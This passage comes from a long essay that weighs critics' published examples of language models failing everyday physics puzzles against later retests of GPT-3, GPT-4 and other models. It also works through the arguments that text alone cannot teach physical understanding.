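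GPT-3 did not improve on one group of prompts, in which an astronaut on the Moon looks towards the Earth during an eclipse and the model has to continue with what she sees. It failed all eight tests in 2020. The newer version failed all four in 2022, and it failed again when Davis asked it to think step by step. In one case it described the Moon's shadow crossing the Earth, which would have been correct on the near side of the Moon, but the astronaut was on the far side, where the Earth is never visible. Few people could answer these questions without some thought, so they hardly count as everyday physics. But they were in the public log all along, and Alexander's retest did not include them.

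### How many failures would an unchanged model solve?

Retesting only failures makes a model appear to improve even if nobody has changed it. Suppose that a model passes 40% of prompts like these, which is about GPT-3's rate on the physical tests in the 2020 log, and that chance alone decides which ones it passes on a given day. A tester collects six prompts that it has just failed and runs them again. On average, the model will now pass

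6 × 0.4 = 2.4

of them. It has a 95% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.6⁶), and an 18% chance of passing four or more. If the tester had also rerun six prompts that the model passed the first time, it would have failed 3.6 of those on average, and the apparent improvement would have disappeared.

The figure of 2.4 is an upper estimate, because some prompts are harder than others. The hard ones are more likely to end up among the failures, and they are also more likely to fail again. If the chance of passing varies from prompt to prompt, with a mean of *m* and a variance of *v*, the expected pass rate when the tester reruns the failures is

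*m* − *v* / (1 − *m*)

If the model has the same chance of passing every prompt, the pass rate on rerun failures is *m*, or 40%. If it instead has a 10% chance on half of the prompts and a 70% chance on the other half, the mean is still 40%, but the variance is 0.09, and the pass rate on rerun failures drops to 0.4 − 0.09/0.6, or 25%. An unchanged model would then solve 1.5 of the six on average. If it always passes some prompts and always fails the rest, it would solve none. It would also fail again on any prompt it failed at temperature 0, such as the sawn door, if the tester reran it at that setting, because an unchanged model would repeat its answer.

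In the 2020 log, GPT-3 failed 22 physical tests, and 8 of those (36%, or about 2.2 out of six) used a prompt that it passed at the other setting. Because the settings differed, this is a rough check rather than a true rerun, but it suggests that the effect was large for this model.

Alexander's 4.5 out of 6 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3 had improved. Marcus suggested that the result might have been a fluke, and it might have been. The nine GPT-2 prompts are better evidence. If GPT-2 had about a one-in-five chance of passing each prompt, in line with its score on Marcus's pilot benchmark, it would have had only about a 2% chance of getting five or more right on a second attempt. Marcus accepted that the probability of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he denied that the models had gained any real understanding.

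### The GPT-4 retest

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the LessWrong user asked it to complete each of the fifteen prompts from Alexander's post in 50 words or less, and reported that every answer was correct. The table shows the results for the four physical examples, from the first published failure to this retest.

| Example | First published answer | Alexander, newer GPT-3, June 2022 | Davis and Marcus, newer GPT-3, June 2022 | LessWrong user, GPT-4, 2023 |
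|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken water bottle | Wrong (GPT-2) | Wrong | – | Right |
| Anvil on a foot | Wrong (GPT-2) | Doubtful | – | Right |
| Dining table and doorway | Wrong (GPT-3), but right at the other setting | Right | Right | Right |
| Cigarette in lemonade | Wrong (GPT-3), but right at the other setting | Right | Right | Right |

GPT-4 was plainly better at these prompts than GPT-3. A model with a 40% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get all fifteen right about once in 930,000 attempts, so luck can't explain this result.

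Memorization is harder to rule out. All fifteen prompts had been on the web for more than two and a half years, and *GPT-3, Bloviator* included the natural solutions to the table problem alongside GPT-3's answer. One reader of the LessWrong post reported that GPT-4 did just as well on reworded prompts, which is encouraging, but the report covered only a couple of the examples.

The retest also used Alexander's selection of prompts, all of which an older model had failed, so it could not have detected newer models failing prompts that older ones had passed. And it left out the physical prompts that were hardest for GPT-3. GPT-3 failed seven at both settings in 2020, and the newer version failed five of those again in 2022, including the rubber band and the father's trousers. None of the seven was among Alexander's fifteen. They would have made a better test of GPT-4 than the dining table,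 which GPT-3 could already solve sometimes.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the whole log on GPT-4 or any later model. More recent retests have covered other subjects. In 2025 another LessWrong writer tested OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on some of Marcus's latest questions, which involved compiling tables of American states. The writer found none of the errors that Marcus had reported. Rerunning the old physical prompts would take little effort, but they have been public for so long that correct answers would be hard to interpret.

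### The forecasts about GPT-4

In June 2022, Marcus offered his one-day bet about GPT-4. He conceded that the model might make fewer "absolute howlers" per attempt, and that breaking it might take three paragraphs instead of one. Alexander refused the bet because he agreed that Marcus and Davis would find many problems. Marcus soon called it a "sucker bet" in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift* and said that Alexander had been wise to decline.

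The day of testing that Marcus proposed never took place on his terms, and his condition that GPT-4 have basically the same architecture was impossible to check because OpenAI kept the design secret. He would probably have won, since Choi presented everyday failures of GPT-4 within weeks of its release, and two determined critics could surely have found more in a day. But when both sides expect a forecast to come true, its success can't show which of them is right. Marcus's forecast would have been more informative if he had named a failure rate, such as one wrong answer in five on new physical prompts that any adult could answer.

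Alexander's own forecast came closer to that. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, and suggested that it might beat a ten-year-old. He had already tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. Marcus complained that the category was too vague, because it could include a hybrid that used deep learning as only one of a dozen mechanisms. His complaint about what a model's success would prove is reasonable, but the model's answers could still be scored against a child's.

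Pinker doubted that bigger models would avoid the published blunders, but he was wrong about the fifteen prompts that people retested on GPT-4. The result doesn't address his separate point about general intelligence.

In *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures*, published in March 2023, Marcus called GPT-4 both amazing and a failure. He judged it clearly better than GPT-3 but "not so far as I can tell, qualitatively better, only quantitatively better". He complained of made-up facts, unreliability and OpenAI's secrecy. He did not list any failures in physical reasoning, although those had come first in his proposed bet, or explain what a qualitative improvement would look like. Getting the dining table problem right every time instead of half the time is only a quantitative improvement, but it is the one that matters to somebody who wants to use the model's answers.

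Marcus has also disputed how his original claim was described. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift* he objected that Alexander had presented the failures as his proof that purely statistical AI was a dead end, when he had offered them only as evidence. The GPT-2 essay supports him, since he wrote there of evidence and of failure "so far". His other writing was less careful. The 2020 article states that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more", and in June 2022 he called large language models "inherently weak" at understanding the physical world unless developers combine them with symbolic systems.

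When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked for tasks that even a GPT-10 would do badly without new ideas, Marcus chose reading whole novels and watching whole films, answering subtle questions about the characters, and telling people when to laugh. He did not mention furniture or lemonade. He promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a model that was simply a bigger GPT-3 could do those tasks.

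In 2025 he commented on Alexander's blog that he had mainly claimed in 2022 that scaling up the training data alone would not solve hallucinations and reasoning, and that this still seemed true. He also argued that well-known examples are a poor test of broad ability because developers can train on them. He was right that they are a poor test, but they were also a poor test when he published them, because a handful of prompts that GPT-3 failed on one try, and in some cases passed on another, was not strong evidence about what larger models would be unable to learn.

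## What became of the puzzles about stacking, drying clothes and turning gears?

### Flour under potatoes, a hat and a bird's nest

Six of the prompts in the 2020 log are about somebody who needs flour to bake bread and finds something on it or in it. Marcus and Davis classified them as physical reasoning, and Summers-Stay ran each one at both settings. Marcus and Davis tried all six again on text-davinci-002 in June 2022. The table gives their marks for the answers.

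| What is wrong with the flour | GPT-3, 2020, temperature 0 | GPT-3, 2020, sampled | text-davinci-002, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sack of potatoes is on top of the bag | Success | Failure | Success |
| A sparrow has nested on the sack and laid three eggs | Success | Success | Success |
| A long-lost hat is on the sack | Failure | Failure | Flawed |
| Layers of potatoes cover it inside the sack | Success | Failure | Flawed |
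| Heavy rain has soaked it | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Somebody has emptied dishwashing detergent over it | Failure | Failure | Failure |

The first four prompts test whether a model can account for having to move what is on top to reach what is underneath. GPT-3 did better at this than its marks suggest. In three of its four failures on these prompts, it moved the obstacle and then made a different mistake. In one, it moved the potatoes correctly but added that someone had stolen the butter. In another, it put the hat on the narrator's head but left out the flour. It missed the point only once, when it proposed washing the potatoes instead of taking them out.

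GPT-3 gave good answers about the nest, such as waiting for the eggs to hatch or going to the store for bread. A model that had only learned to remove whatever is on top would have suggested throwing the nest away.

The last two prompts depend on knowing what water and soap do to flour and have little to do with stacking. GPT-3 did poorly on them. It proposed drying the soaked flour, once with a fan and once on a tarp in the sun. The newer model's answer was to go to the store for more, which is right, because wet flour turns to paste. But every answer about the detergent involved digging through it, although the newer model added that a new sack would be easier.

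Marcus and Davis made no prediction about flour for later successes to refute. The prompts show that in 2020, two and a half years before a stacking puzzle became famous, GPT-3 could already work out, to some extent, which objects rest on others.

### Nine eggs and a laptop

That puzzle came from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper published in March 2023 by fourteen researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. They argued that GPT-4 was a step towards a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. Sceptics had published failures to show what language models lacked, and the Microsoft team presented GPT-4's success on this puzzle as evidence against that view.

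The stacking puzzle was to arrange "a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail" "onto each other in a stable manner", according to Deccan Herald's *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Sébastien Bubeck, the paper's lead author, read out two models' answers in This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a 2023 radio episode. ChatGPT, the older model, suggested standing the bottle on a flat surface, balancing the nail on the bottle and putting the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat and arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square with gaps between them. The laptop would go on the eggs, the bottle on the laptop, and the nail on the bottle cap, point up.

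Bubeck called GPT-4's answer "absolutely the right answer". ChatGPT's answer was certainly wrong, since nobody can rest nine eggs on a nail, but GPT-4's needs closer examination.

The eggs are strong enough. A 1.5 kg laptop and a full half-litre bottle press down with about 20 newtons, or a little over 2 newtons per egg. Eggs differ in size, so the laptop might rest on only three of them, but each would still bear less than 7 newtons, and an eggshell usually withstands 30 or more.

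The nine eggs also fit on the book. An egg is about 4.4 cm wide and 5.7 cm long, so nine on their sides take up at least 13 by 17 cm, and an ordinary hardback is about 15 by 23 cm. GPT-4 was wrong to add that the laptop would "fit snugly within the boundaries" of the book and the eggs, because most laptops are larger than most books. The overhang is not a problem as long as the laptop's centre is over the eggs.

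GPT-4's answer had the laptop's screen facing down and its keyboard facing up. This makes sense, even though it sounds absurd, because a closed laptop sitting the right way up has its screen on the underside of the lid.

The weak point is that eggs roll. If all nine point the same way, the laptop is a slab on rollers. On a table that slopes by 2 degrees, and ignoring drag from the book's cover, it would travel

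½ × 9.8 × sin 2° ≈ 0.17 m

in the first second. The eggs would roll half as far, which is enough to take the front row off most books. The cure is to turn some of the eggs at right angles to the others. An egg rolls easily about its long axis, but to travel lengthwise it has to rear up on its end, which lifts the laptop, and the laptop's weight then pushes it back. With eggs pointing both ways, the laptop has no easy direction to go. Neither This American Life nor the Deccan Herald quotes any instruction from GPT-4 about this.

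The nail is also easy to knock over. If it is 5 cm long with a head 6 mm across, it falls over at a tilt of about 7 degrees.

GPT-4's stack would stand on a level table if it were built carefully and not bumped. A cautious person would probably put the laptop and the book at the bottom and the eggs on top, where they might still roll off but wouldn't bring the laptop down. GPT-4's answer used the facts that books are flat, that eggs can share a load and that a nail can stand on its head, though "absolutely the right answer" is too generous. Luck is a poor explanation for the answer, because the five kinds of object can be stacked in 120 different orders and most of them wouldn't work.

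### What the critics replied

Maarten Sap, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that the Microsoft paper was an example of companies using the research paper format for publicity. He pointed out that the paper's introduction calls its approach subjective and informal. Outsiders also couldn't check the answer, because the team had used an early version of GPT-4, from before OpenAI trained it to avoid hate speech and misinformation. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful.

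These complaints about the evidence are fair, but they don't show that the answer was wrong. One right answer in one published try shows, with 95% confidence, only that the model succeeds at least 5% of the time. The team could have asked again with a melon instead of the eggs. It was more careful with another test, in which GPT-4 wrote code to draw a unicorn. Ece Kamar, one of the researchers, suspected that the model had memorised a drawing. Her colleagues deleted the horn from the code, turned the animal round and asked a fresh session of GPT-4 to put the horn back. GPT-4 placed it on the head.

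Kamar also described the model as "just text in text out", but she meant its input and output when the researchers used it, not the data OpenAI trained it on. Her description therefore doesn't show that the stack is a better test of LeCun's claim about text-only machines than an answer from the public GPT-4.

In the same month, xcorr's blog post *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023) reported a much less impressive answer from GPT-4, to the question of whether somebody who had brought a fork but no spoon could eat their soup. GPT-4 suggested scooping up the soup with the fork, making a spoon by wrapping foil, plastic wrap or paper round the prongs, drinking the broth from the bowl, or borrowing a spoon. The blogger considered the first two absurd and scored the answer 2 out of 4. A reader objected that neither was ridiculous if you couldn't lift the bowl or find anyone to borrow from. The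 reader has a point about the foil, which would hold soup, but scooping with a bare fork is silly. In 2020 GPT-3 had written, at temperature 0, that drinking soup with a fork was impossible.

xcorr followed the anecdote with data, asking GPT-4 which of three objects was the odd one out in 1,000 sets that people had already judged. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 63% of the time, against 33% for guessing and about 92% for a perfect predictor. But this measures whether a model groups things as people do. Somebody could disagree with the majority about an anchor, a banana peel and a recorder and still know exactly what happens when you drop each of them.

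### Later stacking puzzles

Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy (2024), in *Exploring Failure Cases in Multimodal Reasoning About Physical Dynamics*, used a simulation instead of a human judge. They asked how a person who can jump 1 metre could get to the top of a 2-metre platform, given two cubes, a sphere and a cylinder, each 1 metre across or long. They put the question to ChatGPT and two sizes of LLaMA 2, a text model from Meta. They also gave it, with a picture of the scene, to LLaVA, a model that accepts images. Then they built each answer in a simulated world, switched on gravity and counted how many objects stayed in place.

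Most of the planned stacks collapsed. When the models could answer at any length, a third of the objects in ChatGPT's plan stayed in place, half of those in LLaVA's, a quarter of those in the larger LLaMA 2's and none in the smaller LLaMA 2's. The smaller LLaMA 2's plan put a cube on the sphere and the cylinder on the cube, and counted the sphere as half a metre high. ChatGPT and LLaVA did better when they had to answer in one sentence, at least in some versions of the test, but both still included the sphere in their plans.

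Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy missed the easiest solution. They accepted only a staircase of three objects, made from cubes and cylinders. The first step of their staircase is 1 metre high, so they assumed that a person who can jump 1 metre can get onto a 1-metre object. If so, the person needs only a single cube beside the platform, and can jump onto the cube and then onto the platform. The larger LLaMA 2 named just one object in its one-sentence answer, and its score for choosing objects implies that this was a cube or a cylinder. That may have been the best answer any model gave, but the researchers gave it a third of the marks for selection and discounted its perfect score for stability.

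This shows how easily an examiner can get everyday physics wrong, though the plans that balanced things on a sphere are still wrong too. A simulation won't catch the examiner's mistake if a person has decided in advance which objects the answer must contain. *ESI-Bench* (2026) uses the simulation to determine that as well. Its software picks two or three solid objects from a random sample of 200 categories, scales them to the same width, and tries them in every order. An order counts as stable if, after the simulation settles, each upper object is still on top and leans by less than about 26 degrees. Because the objects change every time, memorising a famous stack doesn't help.

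The famous egg-stacking puzzle is no longer much use as a test, because later models could have been trained on many discussions of it. A web guide to writing prompts, *Physical Reasoning*, prints the question in full, with code for sending it to GPT-4.

GPT-4's answer to the egg puzzle undermined the broad view that a system trained to predict words could know nothing about how objects support one another. It didn't refute a specific forecast, because no sceptic had named that puzzle. The 2024 study, which didn't test GPT-4, showed that the ability was patchy.

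### Thirty garments in the sun

In her TED talk a month after the Microsoft paper, Choi presented three questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. In the first, she had left "five clothes to dry out in the sun" and they had taken five hours. She asked, "How long would it take to dry 30 clothes?" GPT-4 answered 30 hours.

The right answer is five hours, because each garment dries on its own and takes no sunlight from the others if there is room to spread them out. With room for only *c* garments at a time, *n* of them would take

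5 × ⌈*n*/*c*⌉ hours

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of batches. If *c* is at least 30, that is five hours. If *c* is 5, it is six batches and 30 hours. GPT-4's figure would therefore be correct for somebody with a very short washing line, and the question doesn't rule that out. But Choi said nothing about a shortage of space, and a person who answered "30 hours" without mentioning one would have made a mistake. The best answer is five hours, with a word about the washing line.

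Choi went back to the question twice that year. Davis, in *Whack-A-Mole*, tells the story in verse, calling the model only "GPT".

| When in 2023 | Question | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Five shirts take five hours. How long do thirty take? | 30 hours | 5 hours |
| 18 June | The same question | Correct | 5 hours |
| 18 June | Five clothes take ten hours. How long do twenty take? | 40 hours | 10 hours |
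| About two months later | The June question about twenty clothes | Correct | 10 hours |
| About two months later | A shirt takes three hours and a pair of pants five. How long do two shirts take? | 6 hours | 3 hours |

These results come from a poem, an unusual source, which leaves out how many times Choi asked each question. But all three wrong answers come from treating drying as a job that grows with the number of items, like painting fences. The model calculated 5 × 30/5, then 10 × 20/5, then 3 × 2. Because the error is the same each time, bad luck in sampling is a much less plausible explanation than it would be for three unrelated slips. Davis concludes that the model hadn't grasped that "Wet clothing dries in parallel", and he seems to have been right about the model as it was that summer.

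Users of OpenAI's forum got better answers. In an undated thread, *This is because I am unable to write academic papers*, one user reports a long version of the question that specifies the same weather on both days and asks how long "each of the thirty shirts" will take. The word "each" helps because it makes it easier to think about one shirt at a time. According to this user, GPT-4 first gave a good answer but began to "act strangely" when told that the older GPT-3.5 had answered differently.

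A second user tried the same thing and posted GPT-4's reply. It still gave the correct answer of about five hours, and correctly explained that sun and wind can reach every shirt if none of them overlap. It added that GPT-3.5's calculation would make more sense for a dryer. But the reply contradicted itself on whether many shirts dry as fast as one. It first criticized GPT-3.5 for assuming this, saying that drying doesn't usually work that way, and two sentences later argued that it does.

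The failure on the original question lasted about two months. The model still got some versions of it wrong until at least August 2023, so Choi was right that the problem went beyond one question about shirts. Her claim that such failures are "an unavoidable side effect" of training by brute-force scale was stronger, and better models alone can't refute it. Choi said in the talk that the newest systems also learned from examples people had written for them and from human ratings. If a later model never made this kind of mistake, she could credit that extra training instead of scale.

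### Two jugs and a bridge over nails

Choi's second question was how to measure six litres of water with a 12-litre jug and a 6-litre jug. The correct answer is to fill the smaller jug. GPT-4's answer was to fill the 6-litre jug, pour it into the 12-litre jug, and repeat both steps. It ended with the claim that the 6-litre jug now held six litres, although the last step had emptied it.

GPT-4's first step already solved the puzzle, since it left exactly six litres in the small jug. After the second step the large jug held six litres, and after the third both jugs did. GPT-4 stopped after the fourth step, the only one that left neither jug with six litres, because it filled the large jug and emptied the small one. GPT-4 probably followed the pattern of a well-known family of harder puzzles, in which the jugs hold awkward amounts, such as three and five litres, and the solver has to pour back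 and forth.

The third question, which most clearly belongs to everyday physics, was whether Choi would get a flat tyre if she cycled across a bridge that hangs above nails, screws and broken glass. GPT-4 answered that she very probably would. The right answer is no, because the bridge keeps the tyres away from the nails.

Choi thought that GPT-4 presumably couldn't work out that the surface of a suspended bridge doesn't touch what is below it. That may be right, but the question is also full of words that usually go with punctures, and these could have misled GPT-4 even if it could reason correctly about bridges. Two more questions would help to separate these explanations. The first would ask whether a cyclist on the bridge would get wet if a river ran beneath it. If GPT-4 answered no, it could work out that a bridge separates the rider from what is underneath, and the mention of nails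 had misled it. The second would put the nails on the bridge, so that the correct answer became yes. A model that had merely learned to answer "no" to Choi's question would get this one wrong.

Nobody seems to have published a later model's answers to the bridge question or to these variations on it. GPT-4 failed in April 2023, but there is no published basis for judging its successors.

### Seven gears in a ring

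LeCun also posed a new puzzle in 2023. Seven gears stand in a ring, each meshed with the two beside it. If somebody turns one clockwise, which way does another turn?

If seven gears are numbered in order around a ring and each meshes with the gears on either side, none of them can turn. Where two gears meet, their teeth have to move together, so neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions. If gear 3 turned clockwise, gear 4 would turn anticlockwise, gear 5 clockwise, gear 6 anticlockwise and gear 7 clockwise. But going the other way around the ring, gear 2 would turn anticlockwise, gear 1 clockwise and gear 7 anticlockwise. Gear 7 can't turn in both directions at once.

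The size of the gears makes no difference. If gear *i* has radius *r*_i and turns at the rate ω_i, counting clockwise as positive, then at each contact

*r*_i ω_i = −*r*_(i+1) ω_(i+1)

Every contact reverses the sign, so after going round a ring of *n* gears and back to the first,

*r*_1 ω_1 = (−1)^*n* *r*_1 ω_1

This is true at any speed when *n* is even, but when *n* is odd it requires ω_1 to equal its own negative, so ω_1 must be zero. *Impossible by Degrees* (2026), a mathematical paper on visual paradoxes, uses odd rings of gears as its cleanest example of parts that fit together locally but can't work as a whole.

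This makes the puzzle easy to get wrong. A model that correctly applies the rule about neighbours from gear to gear, but treats the ring as a row, will confidently give a direction. To avoid this mistake, it has to take into account that the last gear touches the first.

Many people also fail to notice that an odd number of gears meshing in a loop normally can't turn. *A mathematical overview and some applications of gear design* (2022) remarks that graphic designers draw such loops surprisingly often. The paper also presents odd loops that do turn, but these need unusually shaped gears that don't lie flat. LeCun's puzzle therefore isn't everyday physics in the sense of what people know without study. A model that failed it might still know as much about gears as a graphic designer who makes this mistake.

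The evidence about GPT-4 consists mostly of single exchanges that users posted on social media. Some of its answers failed to say that the gears would lock, while others said so after the user added a hint, such as a request to reason carefully or a warning that the person asking was sceptical of AI. These posts can't be used to work out a success rate because users choose which answers to share.

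The hints could work in two ways. A hint might make the model check its reasoning, in which case GPT-4 already had the knowledge and the plain wording had failed to bring it out. Or it might only suggest that there is a catch, and the obvious catch in a puzzle about gears is that they can't move. Asking about six gears with the same hint would show which explanation is right. A model that checks its reasoning will find that the six gears turn freely, while one that is only responding to the suggestion of a catch may well answer that they are stuck.

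Later results on gears come mainly from models that take images as input, and the results are mixed. *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) tested 26 such models and is inconsistent about how they did, listing gear systems among their significant difficulties but describing their judgments about gears and conveyor belts as highly accurate in an appendix. The appendix suggests that gear problems are easy because they reduce to a couple of fixed rules, so a model can turn the picture into a logical diagram and solve that.

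Models can still get even a short row of gears wrong. *Is Better Teacher Supervision Enough?* (2026) compares ways of training one image-reading model under the supervision of another, and prints two models' answers to a question about three gears in a row. The gear on the right turns anticlockwise, and both models correctly answered that the middle one turns clockwise. The first then wrote that the last gear turned clockwise "as well", while the second correctly reversed the direction again. The first model had applied the rule that meshed gears turn in opposite directions, but failed to apply it a second time. This weakness is different from never having learned how gears work, and is more familiar from these models' other mistakes.

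GPT-4 could solve LeCun's gear-ring puzzle with help, as some of its answers show. No one has documented how reliably any text-only model solves it without help, and the puzzle is now so well known that a right answer about seven gears would prove little. A better test would use a ring of eleven gears and add a twelfth in a follow-up question.

### The falling apple

The apple in Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull's March 2023 essay is the simplest of these situations and the hardest to reach a verdict on. If you let go of an apple, saying that it falls is a description, and saying beforehand that it will fall if you open your hand is a prediction. On their account, an explanation must also include the general claim that any such object would fall, and a cause, such as gravity, without which the apple would have stayed where it was. They granted that machine learning can describe and predict,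 but denied that it can explain.

Taken as a claim about what a model can write, this is easy to test. A general rule, a cause and a statement about what would otherwise have happened are all sentences, and anyone can check whether they are right. Changing the situation makes the test harder to pass by recitation:

- If you let go of the apple at the bottom of a swimming pool, it rises, because it weighs less than the water it pushes aside.
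- If you let go of it on the Moon, it falls, but from chest height it takes more than a second instead of about half a second.
- If you let go of it in an orbiting space station, it floats beside your hand. Gravity up there is still almost 90% as strong as on the ground, but the apple and the station are falling round the Earth together.

The space station puzzle is the most useful of the three because it separates prediction from explanation. A model that answered "it floats, because there is no gravity in space" would have predicted the outcome correctly but explained it wrongly, as many people would.

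There is some published evidence that GPT-4 could produce explanations of this outward kind. Its reply about the shirts included a cause, that sun and wind reach each one separately, and a description of what would be different in a dryer. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, told This American Life about a demonstration in the autumn of 2022, when GPT-4 was still secret. GPT-4 answered a school biology exam question and then explained its answer, and Lee was struck that it "just kept using the word 'because'". He had thought of such systems as correlation machines that couldn't possibly understand cause and effect. The reasoning was correct, although biology textbooks contain many correct chains of reasoning that a model can learn from.

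So if the essay meant that a language model can't state the cause of an everyday event and say what would have happened without it, it was already wrong when it appeared. Its authors would probably reply that they meant to contrast how people reach explanations with how these systems learn. The essay argues that people can seriously entertain only certain kinds of theory, while a machine learning system will learn that the Earth is flat as readily as that it is round, depending on what it reads. That claim is about how answers are produced, so asking a model about apples can't settle it.

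## How could a model learn physics that nobody writes down?

LeCun's claim about the table assumed, as other critics did, that a machine that learns only from writing can't know what people leave out when they write. There are two arguments for treating this idea as a principle, one about what words mean and the other about how much language can convey.

### The octopus on the cable

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages by undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

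The octopus can handle small talk because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats something B used to say in similar exchanges, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller say the octopus would have no idea what she meant.

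Their argument has five steps.

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to what a speaker intends to communicate, which is about something outside language.
2. A system trained only to predict text receives only the expressions.
3. Expressions alone don't contain enough information to recover that relation.
4. So the system can't learn meaning.
5. Its replies will therefore sooner or later differ from those of somebody who understands.

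Only the last step is a prediction about a model's answers. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls the argument that language models can't learn meaning convincing under some definitions of "meaning", but objects that the argument doesn't by itself predict how well models will do on tasks carried out entirely in language. Answering a written question about a mug on a table is one of those tasks.

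Bender and Koller expect the replies to differ because people constantly form new intentions, which would require the octopus to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a system that learns general patterns doesn't need an infinite list, because it can respond to messages it has never encountered.

They also put the bear question to a real model, GPT-2. Its first reply was useless, so they wrote a more explicit prompt in which a survivalist starts to give advice. None of the five continuations would have saved A. One was "Take one stick and punch the bear, and then run faster to the store", and another turned into a news report about a captured grizzly. When they gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", it continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any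 model trained only to predict text.

The arithmetic claim was easy to test, and it was proved wrong the same year. Gwern tried the prompts on GPT-3, which had not yet been trained on human ratings. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, Julian Michael's 2020 essay on the dispute, GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Michael adds that GPT-2's arithmetic errors were weak evidence because its training rewarded plausible web text, whether or not it was true.

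Michael doesn't think GPT-3's advice refutes the octopus argument. Bender and Koller meant the bear to illustrate how people deal with new situations, and a model that roughly recalls park rangers' advice hasn't shown that it can deal with them. This is fair, but by the same reasoning, GPT-2's bad advice wasn't evidence for the argument either.

### Two mathematical limits

Researchers have also used mathematics to examine Bender and Koller's third step, that expressions contain too little information. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from an objection that Bender and Koller had partly accepted. Computer code on the web includes tests, which are lines asserting that a piece of code gives a certain result. Programmers mostly write assertions that hold, so the text of the code contains clues to what it does. Similarly,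 people's sentences contain clues to the world because people tend to say true things.

Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner that can check, as often as it likes, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. In simple arithmetic, where an expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can always work out which expressions are equivalent. To label an expression, it goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and uses the first one with the same value, so "2+6" and "5+3" get the same label.

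This can fail when values depend on context. In a counterexample from Merrill and colleagues, programs compare various numbers with a hidden number, which may be infinite. If every number tried is smaller, the hidden one could be infinite or just very large, and no finite set of answers can settle which. Words such as "it", whose reference changes, are common in natural language, which the researchers expect to be harder than code, if anything. But their standard requires getting every case right, whereas a person who is right about cups and tables nearly all the time has learned everyday physics.

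A newer theorem limits how often any system can tell from a message alone what the speaker meant. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, divide the uncertainty that an utterance *U* leaves about the intended meaning *M* into two parts:

H(*M* | *U*) = H(*M* | *U*, *C*) + I(*M*; *C* | *U*)

H(*M* | *U*, *C*) is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener who knows the context *C*, and I(*M*; *C* | *U*) is the part that the context would remove. Suppose somebody says "Put it there", and "it" is equally likely to be any of four objects. The words leave two bits of uncertainty, as much as two yes-or-no questions would resolve. If *p* is the chance of guessing the right object, the theorem requires that

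*p* ≤ 1 − (2 − H₂(*p*)) / log₂ 3

where H₂(*p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the guess is right. The only value of *p* that satisfies this is 1/4, which is pure guessing. No amount of training text can improve on it, whereas a listener who saw the speaker pointing would know at once.

That limit is real, but it applies to working out what one speaker meant on one occasion. What happens to a mug on a moving table doesn't depend on who describes it, so a reader can collect evidence about it from thousands of sentences by different people.

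### What language can convey

Browning and LeCun's argument doesn't depend on a definition of meaning. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Every way of representing the world leaves some information out.
2. Language is good at describing objects, their properties and their relations in the abstract, but it struggles with irregular shapes, the motion of objects and the workings of complex mechanisms.
3. People hold much of this knowledge in other forms, such as images and practised skills, and rely on it to understand sentences.
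4. A system trained only on language has to do without those other sources.
5. So its understanding will always be shallow, however long it trains.

Some of Browning and LeCun's examples are convincing. Nobody learns to surf by reading, and reading a score doesn't replace hearing the music. But those cases depend on fine details of movement and sound, and most of the everyday physics that critics tested doesn't. "The mug is on the table" describes a relation between two objects, which Browning and LeCun say language does well. "The mug moves when the table moves" isn't much harder to put into words. Their argument is stronger for knowledge such as how tightly to grip a full paper cup.

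It also doesn't follow that a model can never learn what is hard to learn from text. A learner may need a great deal of text to pick up information that language conveys badly, but language models are trained on a great deal of text.

The philosopher David Chalmers took the opposite side from Browning and LeCun in a March 2023 debate at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) reduces their argument and Bender and Koller's to the claim that language models don't genuinely think because they have no senses and genuine thought requires senses. He rejects the claim that thought requires senses. He argues that a being that had never sensed anything could still think about numbers, causes and itself, and that if it could read, it could learn about particular things such as Barack Obama or water. Its knowledge would be connected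 to those things through the people who had written about them.

Chalmers accepts that such a being couldn't fully grasp what red looks like, or perhaps space as people perceive it, though it could understand space mathematically. This limit matters little for everyday physics. Somebody who knew only the geometry could work out whether a wardrobe will go up a staircase.

He adds that developers could write out all the data in an image as text and give it to a text-only model. A powerful enough model should then answer written questions about as well as one that received the image itself. This suggests that text can contain the information in principle. But people don't normally describe a kitchen pixel by pixel, so in practice what a model can learn from text depends on what they do write.

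### Reporting bias

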